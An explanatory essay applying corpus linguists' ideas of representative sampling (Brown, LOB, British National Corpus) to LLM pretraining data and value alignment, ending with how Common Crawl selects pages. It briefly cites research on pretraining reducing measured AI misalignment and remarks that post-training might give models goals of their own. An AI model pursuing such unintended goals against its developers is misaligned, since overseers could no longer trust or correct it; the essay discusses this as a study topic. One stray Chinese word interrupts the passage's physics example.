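# What a representative pretraining corpus would mean for value alignment

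## Pretraining data and the linguist's idea of a representative corpus

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of the learning happens in a first stage called pretraining, on trillions of words that developers gather largely from the web. Their choice of text affects how the finished system behaves as well as what it knows. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of texts (corpora), have worried since the 1960s about when a collection can represent a language. Developers of language models seldom think about their choice of text in those terms. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that descriptions of what a model represents rarely go beyond phrases like "a broad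 swath of internet data".

### From text to behaviour

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. For a corpus of N tokens x₁ … x_N, training pushes down the average

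L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave the true next token a small probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers.

L is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If nine in ten replies to a certain kind of forum post are rude, the best-scoring model gives rude replies nine times in ten. Real models never reach this minimum, and they carry over what they learn from one context to similar ones, but training always pushes them towards the proportions in the training text.

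A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text and not much use as an assistant. Given a question about the capital of Peru, it may carry on with four more quiz questions, since quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. Several further stages follow. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so it makes a convenient example:

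- Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, along with a new collection of academic PDFs.
- Midtraining covered 100 billion tokens of selected text meant to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. It included some instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare the model for what came later.
- A short extension on 50 or 100 billion further tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The result of all this is the base model.
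- Post-training turned the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the assistant's side of example dialogues. Preference tuning takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones, for instance those that reach the right result on a maths problem.

The boundaries between these stages are somewhat unclear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that mixes more specialised data with the general corpus.

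Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 37.5 billion tokens for post-training and 8 trillion for pretraining. Token counts probably overstate the imbalance, since developers aim post-training directly at the behaviour they want, and each token may therefore have more effect. The gap in time is smaller. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training.

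A model can learn about conduct as well as facts from all this text, because to predict the next line of a ransom note or a nurse's advice column, it needs some grip on what sort of person is writing and what that person would do next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* to explain AI assistants. In their view, a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the characters available for refinement come from the corpus. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the same work, expresses confidence that this is an important part of the explanation but less certainty that it is the whole. Post-training might also give a model goals of its own, beyond those of any character, and longer and more intensive post-training might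 make future systems less like characters.

In experiments for *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9% by giving extra weight to documents about well-behaved AI during pretraining. The effect was weaker after post-training but did not disappear.

Value alignment here means the degree to which a model's behaviour accords with the values that its makers, its users or society intend it to follow. These values can conflict. A company may want its model to steer customers away from a rival's product while the customer wants a straight comparison, and two societies may disagree about what counts as blasphemy. Grieve and colleagues define alignment by the values and expectations of society, and add that the difficulty lies in deciding where to guide AI systems as well as how. The definition used here doesn't specify whose values count,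 because a corpus that serves one set of values may well not serve another.

### Two samples of the English of 1961

*Representativeness in corpus design*, by the linguist Douglas Biber (1993), is the standard account of what makes a corpus representative of a language. Biber treats a corpus as a sample and calls it representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variability in the population it came from. A corpus with some of every kind of text can do well by this definition even if its proportions don't match the population's, and Biber argued against trying to match them.

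The first step is to define the target population, which for Biber is the whole set of texts that the corpus is meant to stand for. This means deciding which texts belong to it and what kinds of text it contains. Biber distinguishes the kinds mainly by register, a type of text that people recognise by its situation and purpose, such as conversation, news reporting or instructions. Lancaster University's textbook unit *Representativeness, balance and sampling* gives a good reason for sorting texts by situation and not by wording. Linguists build corpora to find out how words and constructions are distributed, so choosing texts for the words they contain would determine the result in advance.

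Nobody has a complete list of written English, so a corpus compiler can't sample from it at random. The compiler instead draws from a sampling frame, an actual list of texts, and hopes that the list resembles written English as a whole. Two early corpora show how much the choice of sampling frame affects the result.

Francis and Kucera (1964), in *Manual of Information*, describe the Brown Corpus, which contains 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each from edited American prose printed in 1961. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to Accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, describe its British counterpart (LOB), which has the same number of extracts from the same year, in the same fifteen categories, ranging from press reportage to romance. The two corpora used different sampling frames. For most categories, the Brown compilers drew from the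 holdings of the Brown University library and the Providence Athenaeum in Rhode Island. The LOB compilers chose books from the subject index of the British National Bibliography, and newspapers and magazines from Willing's Press Guide, a directory of the press.

Biber judges the British frame better, though he grants that the libraries offered clear boundaries and an itemised list. A national bibliography is meant to record what the country published, while a library holds what its librarians decided to acquire, so a pamphlet or a cheap thriller that neither library had acquired had no chance of entering the corpus. Francis and Kucera evidently saw the problem. For daily newspapers they switched to the list of titles the New York Public Library kept on microfilm, and for some of the hobby and popular magazines they went to one of the largest second-hand magazine stores in New York City.

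The better frame was harder to use. The index covered 1960 to 1964, and the LOB team had to discard about 70% of the books they drew because they were from the wrong year. The press guide listed magazines that no longer existed and many minor news-sheets that no library could supply. It also listed some periodicals four or five times under different headings, which would have multiplied their chances of selection in a naive draw.

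The plainest way to draw from a frame is a simple random sample, in which every item has the same chance of selection. Such a sample can miss rare kinds of text by luck. If one title in 500 on the list is science fiction, a simple random sample of 500 titles will contain no science fiction about 37% of the time (0.998 to the power of 500). Stratified sampling avoids this by first dividing the population into categories, called strata, and then drawing at random within each. According to Biber, a stratified sample is never less representative than a simple random one.

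Both corpora used strata, so someone had to judge how many extracts each category would get, which can be easy to overlook given the random-number tables. For Brown, six participants at a conference in February 1963 each proposed figures, which the compilers averaged and later adjusted in a few cases. That is more or less why the corpus has 80 extracts of learned writing and 6 of science fiction. The LOB team mostly copied these numbers but made some judgements of their own, such as weighting national over regional newspapers by 60 to 40 in reportage and editorials because of their circulation and influence. Johansson and colleagues say that their corpus "is not representative in a strict statistical sense". They don't think a purely random million words would have been ideal either, since it matters who reads a text as well as whether it was printed.

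Both corpora sampled only print, so they excluded private letters and everyday conversation. Francis and Kucera also left out verse, drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue, and they called the result a corpus of *edited* American English. A reader who treats it as representative of all American English is assuming a different target population from the one it was designed for.

Against this background, Biber insists on defining the population before worrying about size, whereas compilers tend to ask first how many words they need. Sampling theory also starts with the population and the method of selection, because a larger sample doesn't correct a bad sampling frame. If romances made up 10% of the books printed in 1961 but 2% of the books in the two Providence libraries, a sample of 500 books from the shelves would include about 10 romances. A sample of 50,000 would include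 about 1,000, which is still 2%. The larger sample would give a more precise estimate for the libraries but no better one for American publishing.

Lancaster University's unit says that builders of continually growing corpora seem to assume a corpus will become balanced once it is big enough, which it calls "arguably unwarranted". The argument about the libraries applies equally to Olmo 3's pretraining data, though it is several million times the size of the Brown Corpus. Biber recommended working in cycles: setting out the kinds of text in theory, collecting a pilot corpus, measuring how much the language varies within and between the kinds, revising the design, and collecting again.

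### Representative of what, and for what

A corpus can capture one kind of variation among texts and miss another, a gap in Biber's definition that he and his colleagues later worked on. Gray, Egbert and Biber, in *Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness*, point out that the same corpus may represent a common grammatical structure well and vocabulary badly, since a common structure turns up in nearly every text and most words don't. They also describe a way to check representativeness when the whole population is available, which it usually isn't. Wikipedia, at the time about 5.3 million articles, can be downloaded in full. One can draw samples from it by four methods (simple random, stratified, quota and convenience) at four sizes, from about 53 articles to about 53,000, and compare the rates of particular words and constructions in each sample with the rates in Wikipedia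 as a whole.

*Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022) gives a fuller theory. Its introduction defines representativeness as the extent to which a corpus permits accurate and meaningful generalisations about the linguistic patterns typical of a domain, or area of language use. The test is then whether the corpus supports the conclusions someone wants to draw from it, rather than what it contains. In the third chapter, Egbert and colleagues conclude that nobody can design for representativeness, or judge it, without a specific research goal. A corpus can also be representative only to some extent, in some respects and for some purposes.

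The goal raises two sets of considerations. Domain considerations concern which texts belong in the corpus. The chapter *Domain Considerations* (2022) divides them into three steps: describing the domain as fully as possible, including its boundaries and internal categories; operationalising it by specifying exactly which texts are available for sampling; and sampling from those texts. Distribution considerations concern how many texts the corpus needs, given how much the feature of interest varies between texts.

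Suppose a linguist wants to know how often physicists use the passive voice in research articles. She首先 defines the domain by deciding which journals and years count and whether to include review articles. To capture the distribution, she then needs enough articles for the average rate to stabilize. The same corpus may be far too small for studying a rare technical word, even though the domain is unchanged. It wouldn't show how physicists talk in the laboratory, however many articles it contained.

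Davies (2023) reviewed the book sharply, and he has a stake in the matter because he created the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a billion-word collection that Egbert and colleagues criticise at length. His main complaint is that they fault COCA for not representing the entirety of American English, when he had claimed only that it was balanced across a number of genres. He also thinks they are too lenient on the British National Corpus, which had no web text from 1994 until 2021. They present compound nouns as evidence that the British corpus has the more genuinely academic section, but he counts about 35,000 noun pairs per million words in COCA's academic texts and about 23,500 in the British ones, which by their own criterion favours COCA. Hartle (2024), in *Review*, is more positive and credits the three authors with significant contributions to the field.

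Much of this dispute is about particular corpora and doesn't challenge the definition, but two of Davies's points do. The first is about how finely to divide a domain. Most people read far more words on billboards in a month than in poems, so if a general corpus must contain poetry, as some people insist, then billboards and restaurant menus have a fair claim to inclusion too. Describing the domain "as fully as possible" doesn't specify how fine the divisions should be. That depends on the corpus's goal, which is vague for a general-purpose corpus.

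Egbert and colleagues surveyed thirty corpora and knew of none that had been empirically evaluated for representativeness. Davies replies that academics normally validate a corpus through use, as many researchers get findings from it that agree with those from other corpora and methods. That seems a fair description of how people come to trust a corpus, though validation through use only covers the questions that someone has thought to ask. It is also much closer to how developers judge training data, mainly by training a model on it and testing the model.

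Developers' notion of good data depends on the goal in much the same way. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) calls an example high-quality for a given training run if using part of the training budget on it improves the target objective from the model's current state. The same page could therefore be excellent data for one model and a waste of effort for another, or for the same model a month later. This definition leaves the objective open. For the later base-model stages of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues list mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction following and long-context understanding, but not good conduct.

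The linguist studying physics articles can tell almost from the goal alone which texts to sample, but someone who wants a well-behaved model can't. Grieve and colleagues argue that a society's values show up in its patterns of language use, so a corpus that covers the full range of its dialects and registers should bring a model closer to the values of that society as a whole, and further from those of whichever group writes most. But they concede that a socially balanced corpus of English would still contain racist texts, because some English texts are racist, and that a model trained on it could produce more of them. Their remedy is to deliberately give more weight to some varieties of language, such as those of a disadvantaged group or of people whose outlook society wishes to encourage. The corpus is then no longer a faithful sample of how people write, because its texts have been selected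 with an outcome in mind. This leaves open which population of texts a corpus should represent when the goal is a model's conduct, and whether representing it faithfully would produce the conduct that anyone wants.

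## What the corpus should represent

Biber describes three ways to define the population of texts a corpus represents. A production design covers what people say and write, and a reception design covers what they hear and read. According to Lancaster University's unit, both start from people, so a compiler can pick speakers or readers by age, sex and social class. A product design covers the texts themselves, sorted into categories such as news, fiction and scholarship, regardless of how many people made or read them. The Brown and LOB corpora both used product designs.

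A production design counts a text message to a sister and a bestselling thriller as one text each. A reception design also counts the message once, but it counts the thriller a few million times. In a product design, the thriller fills a slot under crime fiction, and the message probably doesn't get in because hardly anyone would think to create a category for it.

### A trillion tokens of ordinary language

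Biber estimated that a corpus in proportion to ordinary language use would be about 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes. The other 7% would have to hold press reports, popular magazines, academic prose, fiction, lectures, news broadcasts and unpublished writing. If these are shares of the words, a corpus of one trillion tokens would contain:

- 900 billion tokens of conversation
- 30 billion tokens of letters and notes
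- 70 billion tokens of everything else, or 10 billion for each of the seven remaining kinds if they split it evenly.

All academic writing together would then make up 1% of what the model reads.

Nobody has 900 billion tokens of everyday conversation, or 675 billion words at three words to every four tokens. For the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words from the early 1990s, 124 volunteers recorded their own conversations for up to a week. Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, says they produced about four million words. At that rate, recording enough conversation for the trillion-token corpus would take about 21 million volunteers.

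Spoken language is plentiful. If a British adult speaks 15,000 words a day, the country speaks 675 billion words in less than a day. Transcription used to be a serious obstacle. *Aspects théoriques et méthodologiques de la représentativité des corpus* (Arbach and Ali, 2013) cites six hours' work for each minute of speech in one American corpus. Speech recognition has removed most of that work, but people still have to agree to be recorded, and they tend to watch what they say when they know a recorder is running, which makes it hard to sample how they treat each other.

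Biber opposed a proportional corpus. He thought it would tell linguists very little, because they already know that nine in ten texts are conversations and that these resemble one another, while most kinds of text in a language are in the remaining tenth. He also objected that proportions measure only how common a register is, and that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have far more influence than their share suggests.

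These objections apply only in part to language models. After the first few billion tokens, more small talk probably teaches a model little about grammar and next to nothing about chemistry. It might still improve the model's conduct, because people apologise, console each other, turn down requests and admit ignorance mostly in conversation, and an assistant has to do all of that. But friends also gossip and tell white lies, and an assistant's position is closer to that of a librarian or a nurse, who deals with strangers and has duties towards them. No such corpus exists at anything like this scale, so any claim about how a model trained on one would behave is a guess.

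### Counting the audience

A compiler could, in principle, measure the influence Biber describes by counting readers and listeners. Leech (2007), in *New resources, or just better old ones?*, proposed counting them for every text. His unit, the atomic communicative event, is one text passing from one sender to one recipient. A remark to a friend therefore counts once, while a radio programme with a million listeners counts a million times and should have a much better chance of entering the corpus.

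Figures on the language people encounter are hard to get. When someone on a linguists' mailing list asked why nobody had followed even one speaker around to see what language they met in a day, two people replied with similar work. Kren (2014), in *Testing how representative a particular corpus is*, mentioned a couple of surveys in Prague of what people read, which left out speech. Wattam (2014) had recorded his own exposure to language for two weeks. Developers of language models have the same problem, because a copy of a web page doesn't include a count of its readers.

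The British National Corpus is a compromise between representing the language people produce and the language they receive. According to Lancaster University's unit, its compilers sampled many kinds of text to reflect what people produce, and consulted bestseller lists and library loan figures when choosing particular books to reflect what people receive. The *BNC User Reference Guide* gives a practical reason for relying on print. Few people write for publication, so published text is a poor guide to what people write, but it is a much better guide to what they read and is easier to obtain.

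Some small language models have a reception design. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a competition to train models on roughly the language a child receives. The organisers estimated that a child meets between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12, and capped the main corpus at 100 million. About 56% of it is transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% comes from sources meant for children or suitable for them, such as picture-book text and educational videos. The competition aimed to find out how efficiently models can learn from little text, so it offers an example of how to build a reception corpus but no evidence about how models trained on one behave.

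Linguists have also argued against counting the audience. Raineri and Debras (2019), in *Corpora and Representativeness*, introduce a journal issue in which every contributor who took a side favoured production, each for a different reason:

- Egan argues that sampling by reception brings in a lot of deliberately unusual language. Readers recognise it as unusual, and it arguably has no influence on how they speak or write themselves. Advertising slogans and punning headlines would be examples.
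- Perrez and colleagues argue that only production shows how diverse a genre is. Their own subject is political discourse, where linguists have mostly studied presidents and parliaments and neglected what citizens say. A count by audience would make that imbalance worse.
- Grieve-Smith argues that sampling by production keeps a few individuals from dominating the corpus.

I think Egan's argument gets too little attention outside linguistics, and it applies more strongly to language models than to people. People hear much that they would never say. For example, someone can watch gangster films every night and still speak politely to the neighbours.

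Grieve-Smith's study of French negation needed one corpus for what speakers had heard and another for what they went on to say. In pretraining, a single corpus serves as both, because the model learns to produce the same text it takes in. Text that a developer includes because people read it therefore also becomes something the model can write.

That favours production as a guide to how people act, though not conclusively. A model also learns which kinds of text go with which situations, and may produce gangster dialogue only when writing gangster films.

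### What a culture thinks important

A product design avoids counting people, but someone still has to decide which kinds of text matter and how much of each to include. Váradi shows how little evidence there is to guide those decisions. Humour supplied 9 of the Brown Corpus's 500 extracts, or 1.8%, which is representative only if humour made up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote in the year it sampled. Nobody knows whether it did, and finding out would require the representative sample that the compilers were trying to design.

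Biber proposed giving weight to registers that are important in a culture. Váradi objects that Biber gives no way to measure importance, which "throws the door wide open to subjective judgement". He also thinks it unfair to fault proportional samples for failing to show importance, since they were not designed to. Leech makes a milder criticism, which Arbach and Ali quote with approval. He argues that a corpus built on Biber's plan represents varieties in proportion to how much they vary internally, which is a worthwhile goal but different from representativeness.

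A product design would probably make a model better mannered, because it leans towards print, and editors and lawyers have gone over most printed text to remove errors, libel and abuse. The corpus would also pass on the editors' ideas of what is decent and who deserves a hearing.

### A model of a variety of language

Grieve and colleagues argue that a language model is a model of a variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by who produced them (dialect), in what situation (register) and when (period). Twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are one variety, and English as a whole is another. Every corpus represents some variety, even if only the narrowest one that includes all its texts. A handful of British emails and transcripts represents British English, though not very well.

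Grieve and colleagues use the term varietal misalignment for a mismatch between the variety of language that developers intend to model and the one they have sampled, and they consider it a major source of misaligned behaviour. They propose a corpus that reflects the values of society as a whole. It should be balanced across situations as well as social groups, so that the model also meets people's expectations wherever they use it. The compiler doesn't have to state the values in advance, because the texts already contain them.

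The argument for balancing dialects is strongest when the goal is understanding users. A model that has seen only American English is likely to misread a British user who mentions the boot of a car, and the remedy is more British text. Dialect is less closely tied to values. Two neighbours can share a dialect and disagree about abortion, immigration and how to bring up children, so balancing dialects balances opinions only to the extent that the two are correlated.

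Grieve and colleagues also expect balance to reduce stereotyping, because they think models portray some groups badly partly when those groups don't portray themselves. That is plausible, but strict proportions wouldn't help a small group much. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and its members mention it ten times as often as other people do. In a perfectly proportional corpus, outsiders would still write about 83% of the texts that mention it. For members to write most of those texts, the compiler would have to give their writing far more than its natural share.

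Giving some varieties extra weight, as Grieve and colleagues propose, would allow this. But someone would then have to decide which varieties deserve it, and the approach would lose the advantage of not having to specify values in advance. Grieve and colleagues distinguish *balancing* a model's alignment from *controlling* it, and much of their approach's appeal comes from balancing. They argue from sociolinguistic theory and do not train any models to test the approach.

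### Choosing text for the conduct it teaches

A developer could choose text for the behaviour it is likely to produce in a model, rather than for how faithfully it represents the language. The corpus would then include fewer insults and more patient explanations, regardless of how common each is in the language. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they gave extra weight to documents about well-behaved AI.

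How much such reweighting can achieve depends on how clearly a prompt shows what kind of text it belongs to. An idealised model that has learned its corpus perfectly treats the share of each kind of text as a starting guess, and then updates on the prompt. Writing wₖ for the share of kind k, its chance of a rude reply is

P(rude | prompt) = Σₖ P(k | prompt) · P(rude | k, prompt), where P(k | prompt) ∝ wₖ · P(prompt | k).

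A simple corpus might contain only two kinds of text: a support forum where 5% of replies are rude and a hostile forum where 60% are. If the forums have equal shares of the corpus and a prompt is equally likely to appear on either, a model trained on the corpus is rude 32.5% of the time. Raising the support forum's share to 90% lowers this to 10.5%. But if the prompt is a hundred times more likely to appear on the support forum, the model is rude 5.5% of the time with equal shares and 5.1% with a 90% share. Reweighting has little effect here because the prompt already makes it almost certain that the text comes from the support forum.

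Real models learn imperfectly and carry habits from one context to another, so proportions probably matter more than the formula implies. The formula still implies that they should matter most in situations that resemble several kinds of text but match none of them. A conversation with an AI assistant was once such a situation. Grieve and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate a variety of language that has no texts of its own by combining neighbouring varieties, and could create one that doesn't exist yet. An assistant's manner might then come from a mixture of the language of reference librarians, doctors' letters and good teachers. Dialogues with chatbots have since become a variety themselves, and Grieve and colleagues argue that future corpora must include them.

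A corpus could also take a middle course, keeping the whole range of conduct but not its natural frequency. This almost follows from Biber's definition of representativeness, which requires range but not matching proportions. A model trained without any examples of scams, threats or racist jokes may fail to recognise one, and may not understand a user who has just received one. But that doesn't mean the model needs as many examples as the web contains.

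Even if most abusive text were removed from a large corpus, what remained ought to be enough for a model to learn what abuse looks like. If 1% of a trillion-token corpus is abusive, it contains 10 billion abusive tokens. Keeping one abusive text in a hundred would leave 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is within the range that the BabyLM competition's organisers estimated for all the language a child encounters by age 12.

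People who prefer to remove bad conduct from the corpus altogether can answer that a model can also imitate whatever it can recognise, and that later training may not reliably prevent this. Those who prefer the middle course reply that later training is easier when the model can already tell good conduct from bad. This disagreement is empirical, so arguing about the meaning of "representative" won't resolve it.

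### Opinions in proportion

A corpus might also represent a population's opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of a country favours a policy, 30% opposes it and 10% is unsure, a model asked many times should give those answers in those proportions.

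This seems to suit pretraining, which pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus. Sorensen and colleagues found that models tended to match human answers to survey questions more closely before post-training than after it. But the frequencies in a corpus depend on how much each person writes, while a survey counts each person once. If a fifth of the population holds some view and posts about it five times as often as everyone else posts about theirs, that fifth writes 56% of the posts, so a corpus that faithfully represents what people write would make a minority view look like the majority view.

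A developer could correct for this by sampling people before sampling texts. Váradi argues that because nobody knows the true proportions of text types, a corpus can be strictly representative only of features that are recorded independently, such as age and schooling in a census. The compilers of the British National Corpus recruited people by age group and social class, but in roughly equal numbers from each group rather than in proportion to the population. Arbach and Ali report that Váradi considered this lax. Developers can't exercise even that much control over a trillion tokens of mostly anonymous web text.

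Whether the result would be desirable depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for a survey needs a model that answers as the public would, but a person asking for advice doesn't. Suppose 30% of people think it is fine to read a partner's messages in secret. A distributionally pluralistic adviser would tell three in ten users, chosen at random, to go ahead. For most questions of this kind, an assistant would do better to explain the disagreement, as Sorensen and colleagues' Overton model is meant to do. However, that model depends on a judgement about which answers are reasonable, which can't be made by counting opinions.

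### What people leave unwritten

All these designs assume that text is a fair record of something. One long-standing objection is that people don't write about things in proportion to how often they do them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias and pointed out that a computer estimating the frequency of events from text would get a strange picture of the world. For example, "murdered" appears more often than "blinked" in large collections of text, even though murders are rare and people blink thousands of times a day.

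Noam Chomsky made a similar argument against all corpora. In a remark that Raineri and Debras quote, he argued that a natural corpus is bound to be skewed, since some sentences never occur because they are obvious, false or impolite. John Sinclair, a pioneer of large corpora, agreed that corpora are skewed but defended their use. In a passage that Arbach and Ali quote, he replied that linguists sample as other scholars do when their subject has no limits, and stay aware that the sample may miss some patterns or get the proportions wrong.

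Sinclair's reply is good enough for a linguist, who wants to know what people say. Chomsky's three gaps are more troubling for someone hoping that a model will pick up decent conduct. The norms that people keep most reliably are often too obvious to mention. Cashiers don't write posts about not stealing from the till, but a theft may be reported in the newspaper. Politeness also distorts the record. Tact consists largely of deciding not to say things, and a model that learns only from what people did say has no direct evidence of those decisions.

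The damage may be smaller than it looks, because text also conveys judgements. Newspapers report murders far out of proportion to their number, but they report them as crimes and describe the grieving relatives and prison sentences. A model can learn from this that people condemn murder, even if it gets an exaggerated idea of how common murder is. Some texts also state the obvious. Adults tell children to say thank you, to wait their turn and not to hit, but seldom need to tell each other. A corpus with a good share of language for children, like the BabyLM competition's, might therefore contain rules that writers for adults take for granted, though nobody seems to have proposed using one for that purpose.

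### Common views and right ones

If a developer could correct for reporting bias and for differences in how much people write, the corpus would accurately show what a population thinks, but the population might be wrong. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. A model that matched American opinion in 1958 would have disapproved of such marriages, and it would have been well aligned with society under any definition based only on prevailing views.

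The period, the third element in Grieve and colleagues' definition of a variety, therefore matters a great deal for values. A corpus of all surviving English gives a lot of weight to the views of people who are now dead. Limiting the corpus to recent text reduces the weight of attitudes that have already changed, but does nothing about current attitudes that people will be ashamed of in sixty years.

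Defenders of fidelity can reply that a developer who departs from what people think has to substitute other views, and that a company's own moral views are no more likely to be right than the public's and are less legitimate. They can also argue that a corpus with the full range of views includes the dissenters' arguments, since some of the 4% wrote books and sermons. Grieve and colleagues similarly suggest that exposure to more viewpoints and experiences may make a model less prone to unethical behaviour in general.

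The point about dissenters is a good argument for including a wide range of views, but not for keeping them in their natural proportions, because dissenters would be outnumbered. The point about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. It is strongest for questions on which reasonable people differ and a company shouldn't decide for them, and much weaker for racist abuse, which a society's declared principles condemn even though some of its members write it.

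### Whose ideals

If somebody has to choose, the choice will reflect the person making it. Váradi's complaint about Biber's "importance" applies even more to "good conduct", which is at least as hard to measure and more contentious. Even the early corpora involved such judgements. Six academics made the estimates that fixed the make-up of the Brown Corpus. When the LOB team adapted the scheme to Britain, they took four extracts from popular lore and added two to hobbies and two to biography and essays. These choices mattered little because only linguists used the corpora. A company that decides which religious texts or political arguments deserve more weight makes a similar decision for hundreds of millions of people.

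A developer who declines to curate a corpus in effect accepts the preferences of whoever wrote the most, and on the web those are the people with the most time, confidence and bandwidth. Grieve and colleagues quote Emily Bender and her co-authors, who warned in 2021 that large uncurated web datasets encode the dominant view and so further harm people at the margins. Selection also shaped the Brown corpus, since somebody decided which libraries its compilers would draw on.

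Openness would help with this, though it wouldn't make the choice neutral. Lancaster University's unit asks compilers to document their design criteria so that users can judge what the corpus supports, and admits that any claim of balance is "largely an act of faith". Arbach and Ali go further and say that nobody can assess representativeness without access to the selection criteria and the texts. They also describe "participatory representativeness", in which separate teams each contribute a part and no single corpus is treated as representing the whole language. Communities could do the same for pretraining data by choosing texts to represent themselves, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each community.

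Another option is to keep ideals out of the corpus and introduce them in post-training, where a developer can write them down and others can dispute them. The two stages could be separated this way if post-training could override whatever the base model had learned, but experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that it doesn't do so completely.

### Language, opinions and good conduct

A corpus might represent a language, a population's opinions, or good conduct, and much of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same goal. Each calls for a different way of choosing texts and a different test of success.

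If a corpus is meant to represent the language people use to discuss reading a partner's messages, it needs texts by jealous partners, advice columnists and divorce lawyers, in every dialect and register where the subject comes up. Including this full range matters more than getting the proportions right. The developer can check the coverage by measuring whether the model predicts and understands each group's language about equally well.

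To represent opinions on a question, the developer has to count each person once, even someone who wrote a thousand posts. The natural check is to compare the model's answers with a survey. If 30% of the population would answer "go ahead", the model passes when it outputs that answer 30% of the time.

No population of texts exists from which a random sample would yield the right answer when a suspicious husband asks for help with the messages on his wife's phone, because whether an answer is right depends on a standard that someone has to state and defend. The developer can still choose texts that seem likely to teach that standard, but the test of the corpus is then how the trained model responds to the husband.

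## What a web crawl samples

The largest source of text for most language models is Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. Some large companies now run their own crawlers, but outsiders can study Common Crawl's.

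Developers filter Common Crawl's archive before training on it because it contains a lot of spam, navigation menus and abuse. But filtering can only select from the pages the crawler fetched, so Common Crawl is a sampling frame, as the Providence libraries were for the Brown Corpus. Its contents depend mostly on links rather than on librarians' choices.

### How a page gets in

Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023. The database grows each month with links from the latest crawl, smaller crawls run only to find new addresses, and the site maps that website owners publish.

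The next step is to rank the domains (a domain is a site's registered name, such as wikipedia.org). Since 2017 Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain is to all the others:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other domain y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with direct links from three others, and with ten more domains two steps away, scores 3 + 10/2 = 8. A direct link adds the same amount whoever makes it, but a link from a popular site also brings everything that links to that site within two steps.

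Every page inherits its domain's score. Common Crawl then raises the scores of addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while, and takes the highest-scoring ones until it fills a monthly quota. There is no fixed minimum score. Domains with high scores are more likely to be included and also have more of their pages copied, though even Wikipedia is never copied in full. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would include more low-ranked pages and more junk.

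Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl of 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million domains, an average of about 62 pages per domain. About 23% of the addresses were new to the archive.

Links are a poor measure of readership. A village newsletter that everyone in the village reads may have no links to it, because its readers don't run websites. Baack warns that relying on links makes writing from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included in the crawl. The crawl also favours English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

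The number of pages a crawl takes from each site also has little to do with how useful those pages are. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared how fully Common Crawl had copied about 5.7 million hosts (a host is a single web server name, and a domain can have several) with the share of their pages that passed a quality filter for pretraining, and found a correlation of −0.08. Assuming that a host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, the paper estimates that one crawl in early 2024 left unfetched 58 million good pages whose addresses it already had. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts with missing pages.

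Ostendorff's remedy is to fetch three pages from each host, score them, and fetch more from the hosts that score well. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The crawl would supply more of what the filters favour, but that wouldn't make it a better sample of the web. Ostendorff notes that it could reduce coverage of languages and regions the filters score badly. Ranking by centrality also narrows coverage. With room for a tenth of the pages, it reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk), while a random order reached 422.

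### A steady core and a changing edge

Common Crawl's staff say they do not have a copy of the internet. Its engineer told Baack that the crawl was "reasonably representative", but neither he nor its director could say how much of the web it covers, because nobody knows how big the web is.

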